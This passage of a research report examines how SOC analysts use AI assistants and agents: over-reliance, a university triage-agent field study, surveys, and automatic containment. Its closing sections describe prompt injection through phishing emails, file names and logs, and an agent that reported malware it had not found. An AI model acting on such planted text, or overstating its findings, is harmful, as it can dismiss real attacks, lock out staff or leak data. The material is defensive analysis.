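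Microsoft researchers later found similar gains outside these trials. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) found that IT administrators, who are not SOC analysts, were about 35% more accurate with the assistant. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) linked the assistant to a 30% shorter time to resolve incidents in live SOCs in the third month of use, but did not prove that the assistant was the cause. None of these studies tested whether people would catch planted mistakes.

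### Why people accept wrong advice

Over-reliance can mean acting on a wrong recommendation or overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. An analyst who accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict makes both mistakes, because following the advice means ignoring a threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of over-reliance in fields such as aviation and medical diagnosis, and says that the degree varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

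Confident wording seems to make people more likely to follow AI advice. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people judge emails and 24 judge network traffic, with a few doing both. Participants worked alone and with help from a language model. None were professional analysts, though the network traffic group studied or researched cybersecurity. In the email task, the odds that people followed the model's advice were almost five times higher when it gave a definite answer than when it hedged.

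In Tariq and colleagues' study, advice helped more often than it harmed. Across both tasks, people changed a wrong answer to the model's right one 28 times and a right answer to the model's wrong one 8 times. They also kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 14 times, so more errors came from ignoring good advice than from switching to a wrong answer. People caught 75% of intrusions with the model's help, compared with 59% alone, but everyone did the traffic task alone first, so practice may account for some of that improvement.

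People can reject good advice in serious situations too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Training SOC analysts simply to distrust AI could therefore also let attacks through.

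Whether people correct an AI's mistakes depends on effort as well as trust. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), online workers checking AI-suggested labels were less likely to fix a wrong label when they also had to supply the correction. Many SOC tools have the same imbalance, because accepting a verdict takes one click while disagreeing means running more searches and writing a justification.

### Whether explanations help

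An AI's explanation can make a wrong verdict more persuasive, even though it should help the analyst spot faulty reasoning. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made teaching decisions with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Written reasoning significantly increased the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. Highlights direct people back to the evidence, which they can skip when they are given written reasoning.

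Expertise only partly protected people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors got 66% of the questions wrong and the online workers 75.5%. When the AI added only written reasoning to its answer, the tutors no longer had a significant advantage.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports an experiment that compared four kinds of explanation in simulated alert triage. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students classified 16 alerts each.

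| Explanation of the AI's recommendation | Correct verdicts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| A statement of what would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar, with reasoning available on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

A statement of the third kind might be that the alert would rank lower if the outside address were not on a list of known threats, which gives the analyst a specific fact to check. Plain reasoning was the fastest to read, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically.

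Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the findings preliminary because the sample was small. The test also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether any of the four explanations was better than a verdict alone. Participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, whereas university analysts estimated that a real ticket takes at least 8 minutes.

The wider research is inconsistent on whether people rely too much on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to interpret data. Some found over-reliance, and others found little or no sign of it. Ziadeh and Knoche think the findings differ partly because researchers describe tasks poorly and too rarely test the people who would use the system.

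*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. This could explain why the results differ. For example, a link to the log entry behind a claim makes the claim easy to check, whereas an analyst would have to repeat the investigation to test a fluent paragraph about an attacker's likely intentions.

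### How far the results apply to SOC analysts

Many of these experiments tested people who do not work in security. Most of the experiments on security staff were not designed to find out whether they catch the AI's mistakes.

| Study | Participants | Security staff? | Separate results for wrong AI advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 analysts | Yes | Yes, with planted errors |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people in SOC and incident roles | Yes | Not among its published findings |
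| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals, 149 novices | The professionals | No |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | Half | No |
| Tariq and colleagues | 34 people judging emails, 24 judging network traffic (a few did both) | No | Yes, 8 harmful changes |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Tutors and online workers | No | Yes |
| *Bias in the Loop* | Online workers | No | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 military cadets, 702 members of the public | No | Yes |

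Only the phishing trial included both a sizeable group of professional analysts and known AI errors. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) likewise reports that few studies have examined how confidence scores and similar signals affect analysts' escalation decisions.

Training may reduce over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues asked cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to over-reliance than members of the public of similar age and education. They had studied military decision-making and the use of AI, but they also differ from the public in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the training was responsible.

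Everyone in that experiment gave a first answer before seeing any advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance in general. An analyst who has already judged an email malicious needs a reason to reject that judgement before accepting the AI's verdict that the email is harmless. But deciding first means investigating first, so a SOC that required it for every alert would lose most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

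Greater accuracy can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct verdicts in a row has little reason to check the next one. Better AI can still be worth having. If the phishing agent caught 95% of attacks instead of 80%, and analysts still confirmed 88% of those it flagged, they would find about 84 of every 100 attacks without reading any emails it marked harmless. With the 80% agent, they would find about 81 even if they read every email with the verdicts visible.

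## What has changed in SOCs that use AI?

Analysts who use AI now do less searching and less writing from scratch, but they still make most of the decisions about alerts. They also have new work, mainly checking the AI's output. Surveys find that most SOCs use AI in some form, but far fewer get great value from it.

### Four months with an agent at a university

The South Florida fieldwork provides the closest look at a working team. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in the university's SOC and, for the last four, let experienced analysts use an agent the researchers had built. For each of 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026, they compared the agent's draft with the report the analyst filed. Six analysts volunteered and chose which tickets to give the agent. Three of them closed 100 of the tickets.

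Analysts used some or all of the draft's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%), and in 35 of those they kept all of it. The researchers also scored how many words each draft shared with the final report. A report written from scratch still scored about 50%, because it named the same computers and addresses. The median score was 96.7%, and most reports scored either close to 100% or well below it, because analysts usually took a draft almost whole or wrote their own report.

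Analysts sometimes kept the agent's text without agreeing with it. They kept the agent's recommended action on 74 tickets (69%) and deleted it on the other 34, filing those reports with no recommended action. They kept the agent's verdict on 72 tickets (67%). The next table shows what happened to the verdicts. Some of its counts are derived from other figures in the paper.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst's verdict |
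|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | Harmless on all 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | Harmless on 26, uncertain on 12, malicious on 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | Malicious on 22, uncertain on 1, harmless on 7 |

Almost every change made the ticket less serious. In the seven outright disagreements, the agent called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Only one was a clear mistake by the agent, in the case of the computer that had contacted a website for looking up one's own internet address. The alert included, as background, a link to a malware sample that uses such sites. The agent found no trace of that malware on the computer but reported it as though it were there. Banstola and colleagues regard the other six disagreements as judgement calls.

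These results provide very little evidence about missed attacks. Analysts accepted every "harmless" verdict, and most of those verdicts were probably right, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody reinvestigated those tickets, and in Microsoft's phishing trial analysts often failed to catch wrong "harmless" verdicts. Banstola and colleagues note that the analysts had read the agent's reasoning and so could not judge its accuracy independently. They suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets.

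On 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the agent's statement that the evidence was uncertain. They often had good reason. For example, they knew that Cloudflare tunnels were common on campus. But a colleague who reads the ticket later cannot tell that the evidence was ambiguous and that local knowledge settled it.

The researchers think the analysts did not trust the AI blindly, because they edited its work and caught errors. They add that the SOC had not officially approved the tool, so analysts used it at their own risk. People may check less carefully once their managers endorse a tool.

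### Why analysts started using the agent

In the first four weeks, the agent handled only 1.4% of the SOC's tickets. Analysts were reluctant to rely on its text, so on 28 May the researchers added the screenshots described earlier. In the last four weeks of the record, the agent handled 47.9% of tickets, with a peak of 65.4% in one week.

Screenshots made claims quick to check and made the draft look like a finished report. Analysts also had more time to get used to the agent, and in July the researchers added a new report layout based on the analysts' comments. Only three tickets predate the screenshots, so a precise before-and-after comparison is impossible. Still, the researchers, who were working in the room, saw attitudes shift most when the screenshots were added.

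Analysts also rewrote the agent's instructions to suit themselves. The median overlap score was 98.2% for the 55 tickets run under an analyst's own system prompt and 69.8% for the 38 run under the original. Part of this gap may come from which analysts wrote prompts and which tickets they chose. The gap is better evidence that the reports matched analysts' preferences than that the investigations improved.

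Analysts rarely wrote back to the agent. They sent it a further message on 17 tickets, most often to ask for the raw evidence or a different format. On the rest, they waited for the draft and then either used it or did not use it.

### How much time the agent saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time they spent on a ticket. The estimate combines measured times with what the analysts said in interviews.

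| Analyst | Own estimate of manual time | Median time with the agent | Own estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10 to 20 minutes | 9.9 minutes | About half |
| A3 | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of alert | 7.6 minutes | About 40% |
| A5 | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one | 20.6 minutes | 10 minutes per ticket |

The measured times include interruptions, so the working time with the agent was probably shorter. But the manual times are guesses, and analysts may have given the agent tickets they expected it to handle well. A5's times show a saving only if most of that analyst's tickets were complex. People can also badly misjudge how much time they save, as the novices in Microsoft's earlier trial did. The agent probably saved time at the university, but the 30% to 50% figure is rough.

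Closing times may also not measure the full benefit. A2 said the agent took over "boring procedural tasks" and left more time to examine tickets in depth. By the last two weeks, A2 was using it on every ticket.

The study covers one university, and the people who built the agent also judged how well it did. Only experienced analysts had access, so the results don't show how a newcomer would use it.

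### What analysts asked GPT-4

Many analysts use AI more simply, by typing questions into a chat window. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts, all volunteers, worked at eSentire, which runs a managed SOC, and 24 of them were tier 1 analysts. The model could not search the internet or the company's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data.

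About 31% of the questions were about commands. An analyst would paste one in and ask what it did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, often as short as "make this better", and 11% were about scripts and other code. Most exchanges were brief, and 57% of the conversations with more than one question had exactly two.

Only about 4% of the questions asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence that helps them decide for themselves. Another possible explanation is that analysts had little reason to ask for a verdict, because a chatbot that cannot see the customer's records can rarely give a well-founded one. At the university, where the agent could run searches, every draft came with a verdict, and analysts kept two-thirds of them.

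Use grew over the ten months from fewer than 10 questions a day to more than 30, but a few people accounted for much of it. One analyst asked about 600 questions, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. Thirteen of the light users stopped within two months. Most of them showed no sign of frustration, but three stopped around the time of an apparent problem, such as two wrong answers in a row or a refusal.

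The records show what analysts wanted from the model but not whether it helped. Singh and colleagues had no data on speed or accuracy, and some of the use may have come from curiosity about a new tool. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, funded the research. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, researchers will next study two years of use and ask analysts about their experience.

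### What practitioners accept and reject

To find out whether other SOCs use AI in similar ways, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. All 25 had used language models. Between them, they came up with 15 uses and placed each on a grid by how much difference it would make and how feasible it was. The table gives some of the uses closest to an analyst's work.

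| Use | Practitioners' view | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Writing incident reports | Valuable and feasible | One SOC moved from testing to regular use during the study |
| Summarising reports about new threats | Helpful, according to almost everyone | Already common |
| Explaining unfamiliar logs | Very useful, especially under time pressure | One person gave a model a Cisco device's manual so that it could explain the device's log |
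| Training new staff | Good | One large company generates lessons and tests for its new analysts |
| Writing SIEM searches | Good when built into the SIEM | General chatbots often wrote faulty searches |
| Triage | Worthwhile as help, but most opposed full automation | One analyst found the answers too generic |
| Finding attacks directly in raw logs | Hard to do | Nobody reported doing it |

Practitioners were most comfortable using AI for tasks that are mainly reading and writing. They objected to using it for detection partly because a model may give different answers to the same input. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one red teamer said. The volume of data was another obstacle, since a SOC can log millions of events a day.

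The main complaint about triage and investigation was that models lacked local knowledge. One manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night can look like data theft, and the model had no data showing that these transfers were routine. About half of the interviewees blamed their own SOC for such failures, saying it had not given the model the right data. Many organisations run security products that do not exchange data easily, so connecting a model to all of them is a substantial project.

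Some of the technical objections may already be out of date. The interviews began in January 2025, and a few interviewees said that a language model could never unravel disguised malware code. Thurner and colleagues expect the organisational problems to outlast the limits of any particular model. They also warn that their interviewees know more about SOCs than about language models and may have misjudged the cause of some failures.

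### From false alarms to missed attacks

Before language models, SOC staff complained mostly about false alarms, but the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried more about missing real attacks. One head of security said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

When a model rather than an analyst sorts the alerts, it can filter out many of the false alarms, but analysts may never see an attack that it wrongly dismisses.

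Practitioners rated over-reliance highest of the five risks they were asked about. A manager described how it could develop. People find that a model works well at home, then find the same at work. One day they skip the review because that is easier, and later they skip it again. They gradually leave more of the decisions to the model, although nobody chose to do so. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check the model's output. Others blamed tiredness, time pressure, inexperience and the model's persuasive explanations for wrong answers. Some also thought that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

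Most practitioners wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would reduce missed attacks, but it would also bring back some of the old problem of analysts having to sift through false alarms.

Interviewees recommended safeguards that they mostly did not have. In almost every interview, someone proposed having the model retrieve the SOC's own documents and past cases before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Only one person reported using it. Many also proposed training a model further on security data, but nobody had done so. Interviewees were adopting AI anyway because they believed competitors and attackers were doing the same.

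These are opinions, and the study's design may have shaped them. The researchers recruited people interested in language models, mostly in Western Europe, and asked them to draw an ideal workflow that used one. They also showed participants a list of risks that included over-reliance, which participants might have mentioned less often without prompting.

### How many SOCs use AI, and how much they gain

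Two of the main surveys come from the SANS Institute. Crowley (2026) reports on SOCs, and *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers AI in security work more generally. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs.

The 2026 report of SOC-CMM, a scheme that SOCs use to assess how well developed they are, includes a third survey, with direct questions about the value of AI. Cybersensus, a security website, gives the main results, and The Hacker News (2026) reports the same survey dates and sample. Two vendors have published more positive figures. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) draws on a survey it commissioned from the research firm Omdia, and Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) presents the company's own survey.

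| Survey | Respondents | Use of AI | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley | 444 people in security operations | 79% use AI or machine learning, 36% as a defined part of operations | No overall rating |
| Bromiley | 536 people at organisations using or planning to use AI | 78% use it for security | 63% report significant shortcomings in detecting or responding to threats |
| SOC-CMM | About 200 SOCs | 65% use ready-made tools without customising them | 10% excellent value, 19% good, 71% some or none |
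| Rapid7 | 500 security professionals | Not given | 97% report positive outcomes |
| Prophet Security | Not given | 40% have deployed it, 56% are testing or evaluating it | 72% of users say it cut investigation time by at least a quarter |

The figures for AI use differ partly because the survey questions differed. Crowley's 79% includes machine learning, which SOCs used long before they had language models. It also includes the 43% who said AI tools were in use but not part of the defined workflow, which can mean that an analyst occasionally pastes a command into a chatbot. Prophet Security's 40% probably reflects a narrower idea of deployment.

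Reports of shortcomings have risen along with use. In Bromiley's survey, the share of respondents reporting significant shortcomings rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026, while the share whose organisations were using AI rose from 50% to 78%. Wider use would lead more people to notice failures even if the tools had not got worse. About two-thirds said that AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. Only one in ten respondents was a SOC analyst, so these figures describe security staff in general.

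The SOC-CMM results are people's own ratings, although Cybersensus and The Hacker News both call them the first objective benchmark of AI's value in the SOC. The 71% combines SOCs that found some value with those that found none. The published summaries do not give separate figures, so it is unclear whether most of that group benefited modestly or not at all.

The 71% also conflicts less with Rapid7's 97% than it seems to, because someone who rates AI as having "some value" could truthfully report a positive outcome. Asking whether anything improved will almost always get more positive answers than asking how much it improved. Rapid7 has an interest in getting positive answers.

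### Why wide use can bring modest value

Many SOCs that use AI do not rely on it heavily. Among the organisations in Bromiley's survey that use AI, 21% were still experimenting and 33% had deployed it but did not consider it essential. Teams that could easily do without AI are unlikely to have seen it change their results much.

A large time saving on one task can be a small saving across the whole job. The university's agent handled 47.9% of tickets in the last four weeks. If it saved 30% to 50% of the time on each, and those tickets would otherwise have taken an average amount of time, the SOC saved 14% to 24% of its ticket time. The saving as a share of analysts' total working time would be smaller, because they also do other work.

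Analysts spend some of the time AI saves checking its work. To review a draft properly, an analyst has to look at the evidence behind it, and following a wrong lead can take more time than the AI saved on the previous ticket. One respondent in Bromiley's survey described treating AI as "a digital intern" whose work the team checks.

Ready-made tools also lack the local knowledge that triage depends on. According to Cybersensus, SOCs that use AI without customising it report the least value. This fits the examples of the nightly backups and the Cloudflare tunnels. But a SOC with the time and skill to customise its tools is probably better run in other ways, so customisation may not explain the whole difference.

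Several AI tools may be less useful than one good one. Cybersensus describes an analyst with separate assistants in the SIEM, the endpoint software and the ticketing system. None of the assistants has access to what the others have found, so the analyst still has to carry information between them. At the university, a single agent that could search across the systems removed much of this work.

Finally, few organisations track AI's recall, the share of real attacks it detects, though this is the most important measure. In Bromiley's survey, only 25% did so, while 45% judged AI by the time and money it saved. An organisation that measures only time could report a success while missing more attacks. It could also be disappointed by a tool that had improved detection.

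### How tier 1 tasks have changed

The table summarizes the evidence on each part of a tier 1 analyst's work. Much of it comes from the university, where the agent could reach most of the systems that analysts use. In a SOC that has only a chatbot, analysts still do the searches themselves. How these changes affect the number of entry-level jobs is a separate question.

| Task | Who does it now | Evidence |
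|---|---|---|
| Closing the most predictable alerts | AI, in some SOCs | Turcotte and colleagues found that the Sophos classifier cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61% |
| Looking up addresses, searching logs and identifying devices | AI, where an agent has access | The university's agent did this, though analysts filled gaps by hand on 12 of 108 tickets |
| Working out what a command or script does | Shared | These made up 42% of the questions in the study by Singh and colleagues |
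| Writing the report | Shared | University analysts reused draft text on 98 of 108 tickets, and 22% of the questions to GPT-4 concerned writing |
| Reaching a verdict | Shared, with the analyst deciding | University analysts kept 67% of the agent's verdicts, and most people interviewed by Thurner and colleagues wanted help rather than automation |
| Applying local knowledge | Still human | Analysts closed 15 tunnel alerts that the agent had called uncertain |
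| Deciding what to do about an alert | Mostly human | University analysts deleted the agent's recommended action on 34 of 108 tickets |
| Handing over to the next shift | Probably still human | None of these studies measured it |
| Checking the AI's work | New | About two-thirds of respondents to Bromiley said AI had misled their team in the past year, and 50% said that existing roles now included overseeing or integrating AI |
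| Writing instructions for the AI | New | University analysts used their own system prompts on 55 of 108 tickets |

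## What happens when AI acts on its verdicts, or an attacker misleads it?

Software that acts on its own verdicts can disable an account or cut a computer off the network before an analyst has opened the alert. SOCs call actions like these containment. They can stop an attack, but if the verdict is wrong, they can lock employees out or stop a service, and an attacker may be able to cause that on purpose.

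In real incidents, automatic containment has stopped an attack and has also confused a security team. In one experiment, a simulated intruder used automatic containment to lock every user out of a test network. Government agencies and practitioners also warn that attackers could mislead AI agents through text, but researchers have measured this risk much less.

### Faster attacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises how the agency thinks these attacks work. Attackers connect software designed for testing an organisation's defences to a cheap open model, or to a commercial model through an illegal reseller. The resulting agent works faster and searches more thoroughly than a person, and it costs little to run.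 Attackers reportedly used one of these programs, ARTEX, against the European Commission in October.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice issued on 5 December, describes campaigns in which AI agents have targeted organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. The agents combine several minor configuration faults to gain administrator privileges. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the notice names no victims. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Words like "marked" and "numerous" don't show how much these attacks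 have increased.

The rise is also very recent. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding far more vulnerabilities but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the NCSC's later statement, because the agency found that the attackers were using only old weaknesses. It said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's own casework, similarly concludes that AI mostly speeds up familiar operations and that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack is limited.

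An organisation can therefore avoid most of these attacks by fixing known weaknesses, and the argument for automatic containment applies to those that still get in.

### The case for automatic containment

An AI-driven attack may leave too little time for a person to respond. The SANS Institute reports that in one incident an attacking agent issued about 20,000 commands in four days, an average of one every 17 seconds. SANS also estimates that AI is about 47 times as fast as human attackers at gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. At that ratio, work that takes a person eight hours would take an agent about ten minutes. An analyst can take that long to investigate one serious alert, even if they start immediately. The estimate is rough and relies partly on research by CrowdStrike and Horizon3, which both sell security products.

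The FBI recommends automating basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems. Staff would review the action afterwards and decide what else to do.

Microsoft reports that an attacker used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch malicious code on a computer at the company QNET. Microsoft's Defender software automatically cut the computer off the network, which Microsoft says stopped the attack. This is Microsoft's account of its own product, and one success does not show how often the software isolates the wrong computer.

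The need for speed is a reason to automate, but automation does not always require AI. A fixed playbook can disable an account within seconds, and at the Illinois centre, software already blocked the source of about 45% of network alerts. AI could extend automatic action to cases that no playbook writer foresaw, but nobody will have checked the response to those cases beforehand.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He does not think autonomous defences are mature enough to rely on. When an attacker's agent fails, it can usually try again, but a defender's agent could mistakenly shut down its own organisation's payroll system.

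The NCSC says current attack agents are noisy and easy to detect, although later ones may be stealthier. A noisy attack gives a SOC more chances to notice it, so the SOC may not have to act on the first doubtful alert.

### What a wrong action costs

A false alarm rate that analysts can tolerate when an AI agent only escalates alerts may be far too high when the agent also contains threats. A wrong escalation takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a wrong containment affects people outside the SOC. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, 10 of them from attacks, the AIDA agent would escalate about 117 harmless alerts. If it also isolated the computer behind each one, it could interrupt the work of more than 100 people to respond to 10 real attack alerts.

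Microsoft says it designs its automatic actions to keep false positives low. Its software combines evidence from computers, accounts and email before it acts, so a single suspicious address is not enough for it to isolate a machine.

Even a correct action can cause trouble if the SOC doesn't know that software took it. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS research paper, describes an incident from spring 2025. An employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts saw the restrictions spreading and thought an intruder was moving through the network. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that they called in the security leadership before they discovered that their own software was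 responsible.

Containment can also destroy evidence. Some malicious code exists only in a computer's working memory, so switching the computer off erases it. Unplugging the network cable keeps the memory intact but prevents a remote security team from examining it. Microsoft's isolation feature, which was in preview in May 2026, blocks most traffic but keeps the computer connected to the security service. Robert Enderle, an IT consultant, told CSO Online that this preserves the evidence and gives the SOC time to investigate.

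The table compares common actions by how many people a mistake would affect and how easily the SOC could reverse it. The details vary between networks.

| Action | Who loses access after a mistake | How to reverse it | What the organisation may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Anyone who uses a service at that address | Remove the block | Little, unless the service is important |
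| Isolate an employee's computer | One person | Release it or wait for the time limit | Some working time |
| Disable an ordinary account | One person, on every system | Re-enable the account | Some working time |
| Switch off a computer | Its users | Switch it on again | Evidence in memory, permanently |
| Revoke a credential used by software | Everyone who relies on that software | Issue a new credential and update the software | The service, until someone updates it |
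| Isolate a server that handles logins | Possibly everyone | Reconnect the server | Many services at once |
| Disable the administrators' accounts | The people who run the network | Use another administrator account, if one still works | Time during a possible attack |

The harm from a mistaken action depends on how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. Switching off a laptop affects one person but may erase the only trace of an intruder. Disconnecting a login server is easy to reverse, but it may stop the whole organisation from working until someone reconnects it.

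Microsoft limits its isolation feature to employees' workstations, and each isolation ends after a set time unless staff release the computer sooner, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* explains that isolating an entire important server could disrupt the business, so Microsoft offers narrower containment that depends on the server's role.

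The FBI advises caution even with a seemingly minor action like blocking an IP address. In its notice, it lists 102 addresses linked to the recent attacks and asks organisations to investigate them before blocking any. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless business in December. A playbook that automatically blocked the whole list could cut off a supplier.

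### How an attacker can trigger containment on purpose

Enriquez also tested whether an intruder could make automatic containment harm the organisation it protects. He built a test network with 18 users and simulated a hands-on attack involving several accounts. The activity triggered a high-confidence response from Defender, which disabled all 18 accounts, including the local administrator's, and nobody could use the network's central account system.

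Each of these actions may have been reasonable on its own, since disabling an account is the normal response when an intruder seems to be using it, but doing it 18 times caused the damage. Enriquez argues that such software assesses the threat without consistently accounting for how its response will affect the whole system. He recommends extra safeguards for powerful accounts and limits that account for the whole system. For example, the software might need approval before disabling the last working administrator account.

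The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is in a real company. It covered one product on a small test network, and a large company would have more administrators and probably more safeguards. The simulated intruder was already active across several accounts. Someone with that much access could do serious damage in other ways, though locking out the defenders would give the intruder more time. Johannes Ullrich, SANS's dean of research, told CSO Online that if an organisation leaves such features unconfigured, attackers could use them to delay a response.

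Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should leave automatic disruption on, because even a few extra minutes can make an attack much more damaging. Customers can exclude particular users, devices or addresses and can reverse any action, but reversing one requires a working administrator account, which the test network no longer had.

Excluding administrators from automatic containment would solve that problem but leave accounts that attackers particularly want without that protection. In its documentation, Microsoft advises against exclusions in general because they weaken protection. A reasonable compromise might be to exclude a separate emergency account that is kept offline, since an intruder would have less chance to steal it.

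### Why triage agents are open to manipulation

Enriquez triggered Defender through activity on the network. An AI agent built on a language model can also be misled by what it reads, because it receives its instructions and its evidence as text in the same conversation. Developers train models to prioritize the instructions, but a model may still treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read.

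Triage agents are especially exposed because attackers write much of the material that a SOC investigates. Attackers write the phishing emails and name the malicious files, and some of the text in their web requests ends up in server logs. An agent has to read this material to do triage.

An attacker can also mislead an agent with false evidence that contains no instructions. The FBI warns that some attackers change the label their software sends to servers so that the traffic looks like authorised security testing. This could deceive a human analyst too, because many of the harmless alerts at the Illinois centre came from security firms the centre had hired. Both people and AI can protect against this by checking the claim against a source the attacker cannot edit, such as the SOC's own schedule of tests.

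A few words can sway an agent even when nobody chose them to deceive it. The university's agent recommended isolating a server because of an image's file name. It had read-only access, but an agent with permission to isolate servers might have taken the server offline.

What a deceived agent can do depends on its permissions:

- An agent that only drafts reports can give an analyst a wrong verdict, which the analyst may accept.
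- An agent that closes alerts can dismiss a real attack without anyone seeing it.
- An agent that contains threats can lock out the wrong person.
- An agent that can send information outside the organisation can leak what it has read.

A second model that checks the first offers limited protection if both read the same text. In AIDA, for example, the challenger and judge receive the evidence the investigator collected, so misleading text could influence all three. AIDA's rule that a dismissal needs evidence gives more protection if that evidence comes from records the attacker could not have written, such as the organisation's device register.

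### How strong the evidence of manipulation is

Little published evidence shows how often attackers succeed in manipulating triage agents. Ndichu and colleagues list resistance to attackers among the persistent gaps in research on alert screening. For systems based on language models, they recommend testing resistance to prompt injection and auditing what each tool is allowed to do. The accuracy figures discussed earlier came from recorded or staged attacks and did not measure how agents respond to text written to deceive them. An agent that missed 3% of those alerts could miss many more when an attacker knows that an AI agent will read the evidence.

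SOC practitioners worry about attackers misleading AI. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list of risks they showed their 25 interviewees because they wanted to ask about consequences rather than methods of attack. Interviewees kept raising it anyway, along with data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. Because nobody had prompted them, this is better evidence of concern than their ratings of the listed risks, though it does not show that such attacks are common.

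The FBI recommends that any internal AI system that reads untrusted outside information be unable to make payments, modify records or change system settings without a person's approval. This limits the damage an attacker can do by manipulating the model.

This advice conflicts with the FBI's call for automatic containment when an AI agent both reads emails and can disable accounts. A SOC could follow both recommendations by separating the two jobs. Detection software that responds to activity, such as a burst of logins with a stolen password, could act immediately, while an agent that reads text written by outsiders would only advise. Enriquez's experiment shows that attackers can manipulate detection software too, but they have to produce convincing activity on the network, which is harder than writing misleading text.

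### How much access to give an agent

Attackers who take control of an AI agent gain whatever access the organisation has given the agent. An employee with the same access might notice a strange request and ask a colleague about it, but an AI tool may carry it out.

The NCSC's general advice on AI agents is to give an agent the minimum access it needs for the shortest possible time, and never unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The agency also says that an agent is not ready for use if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

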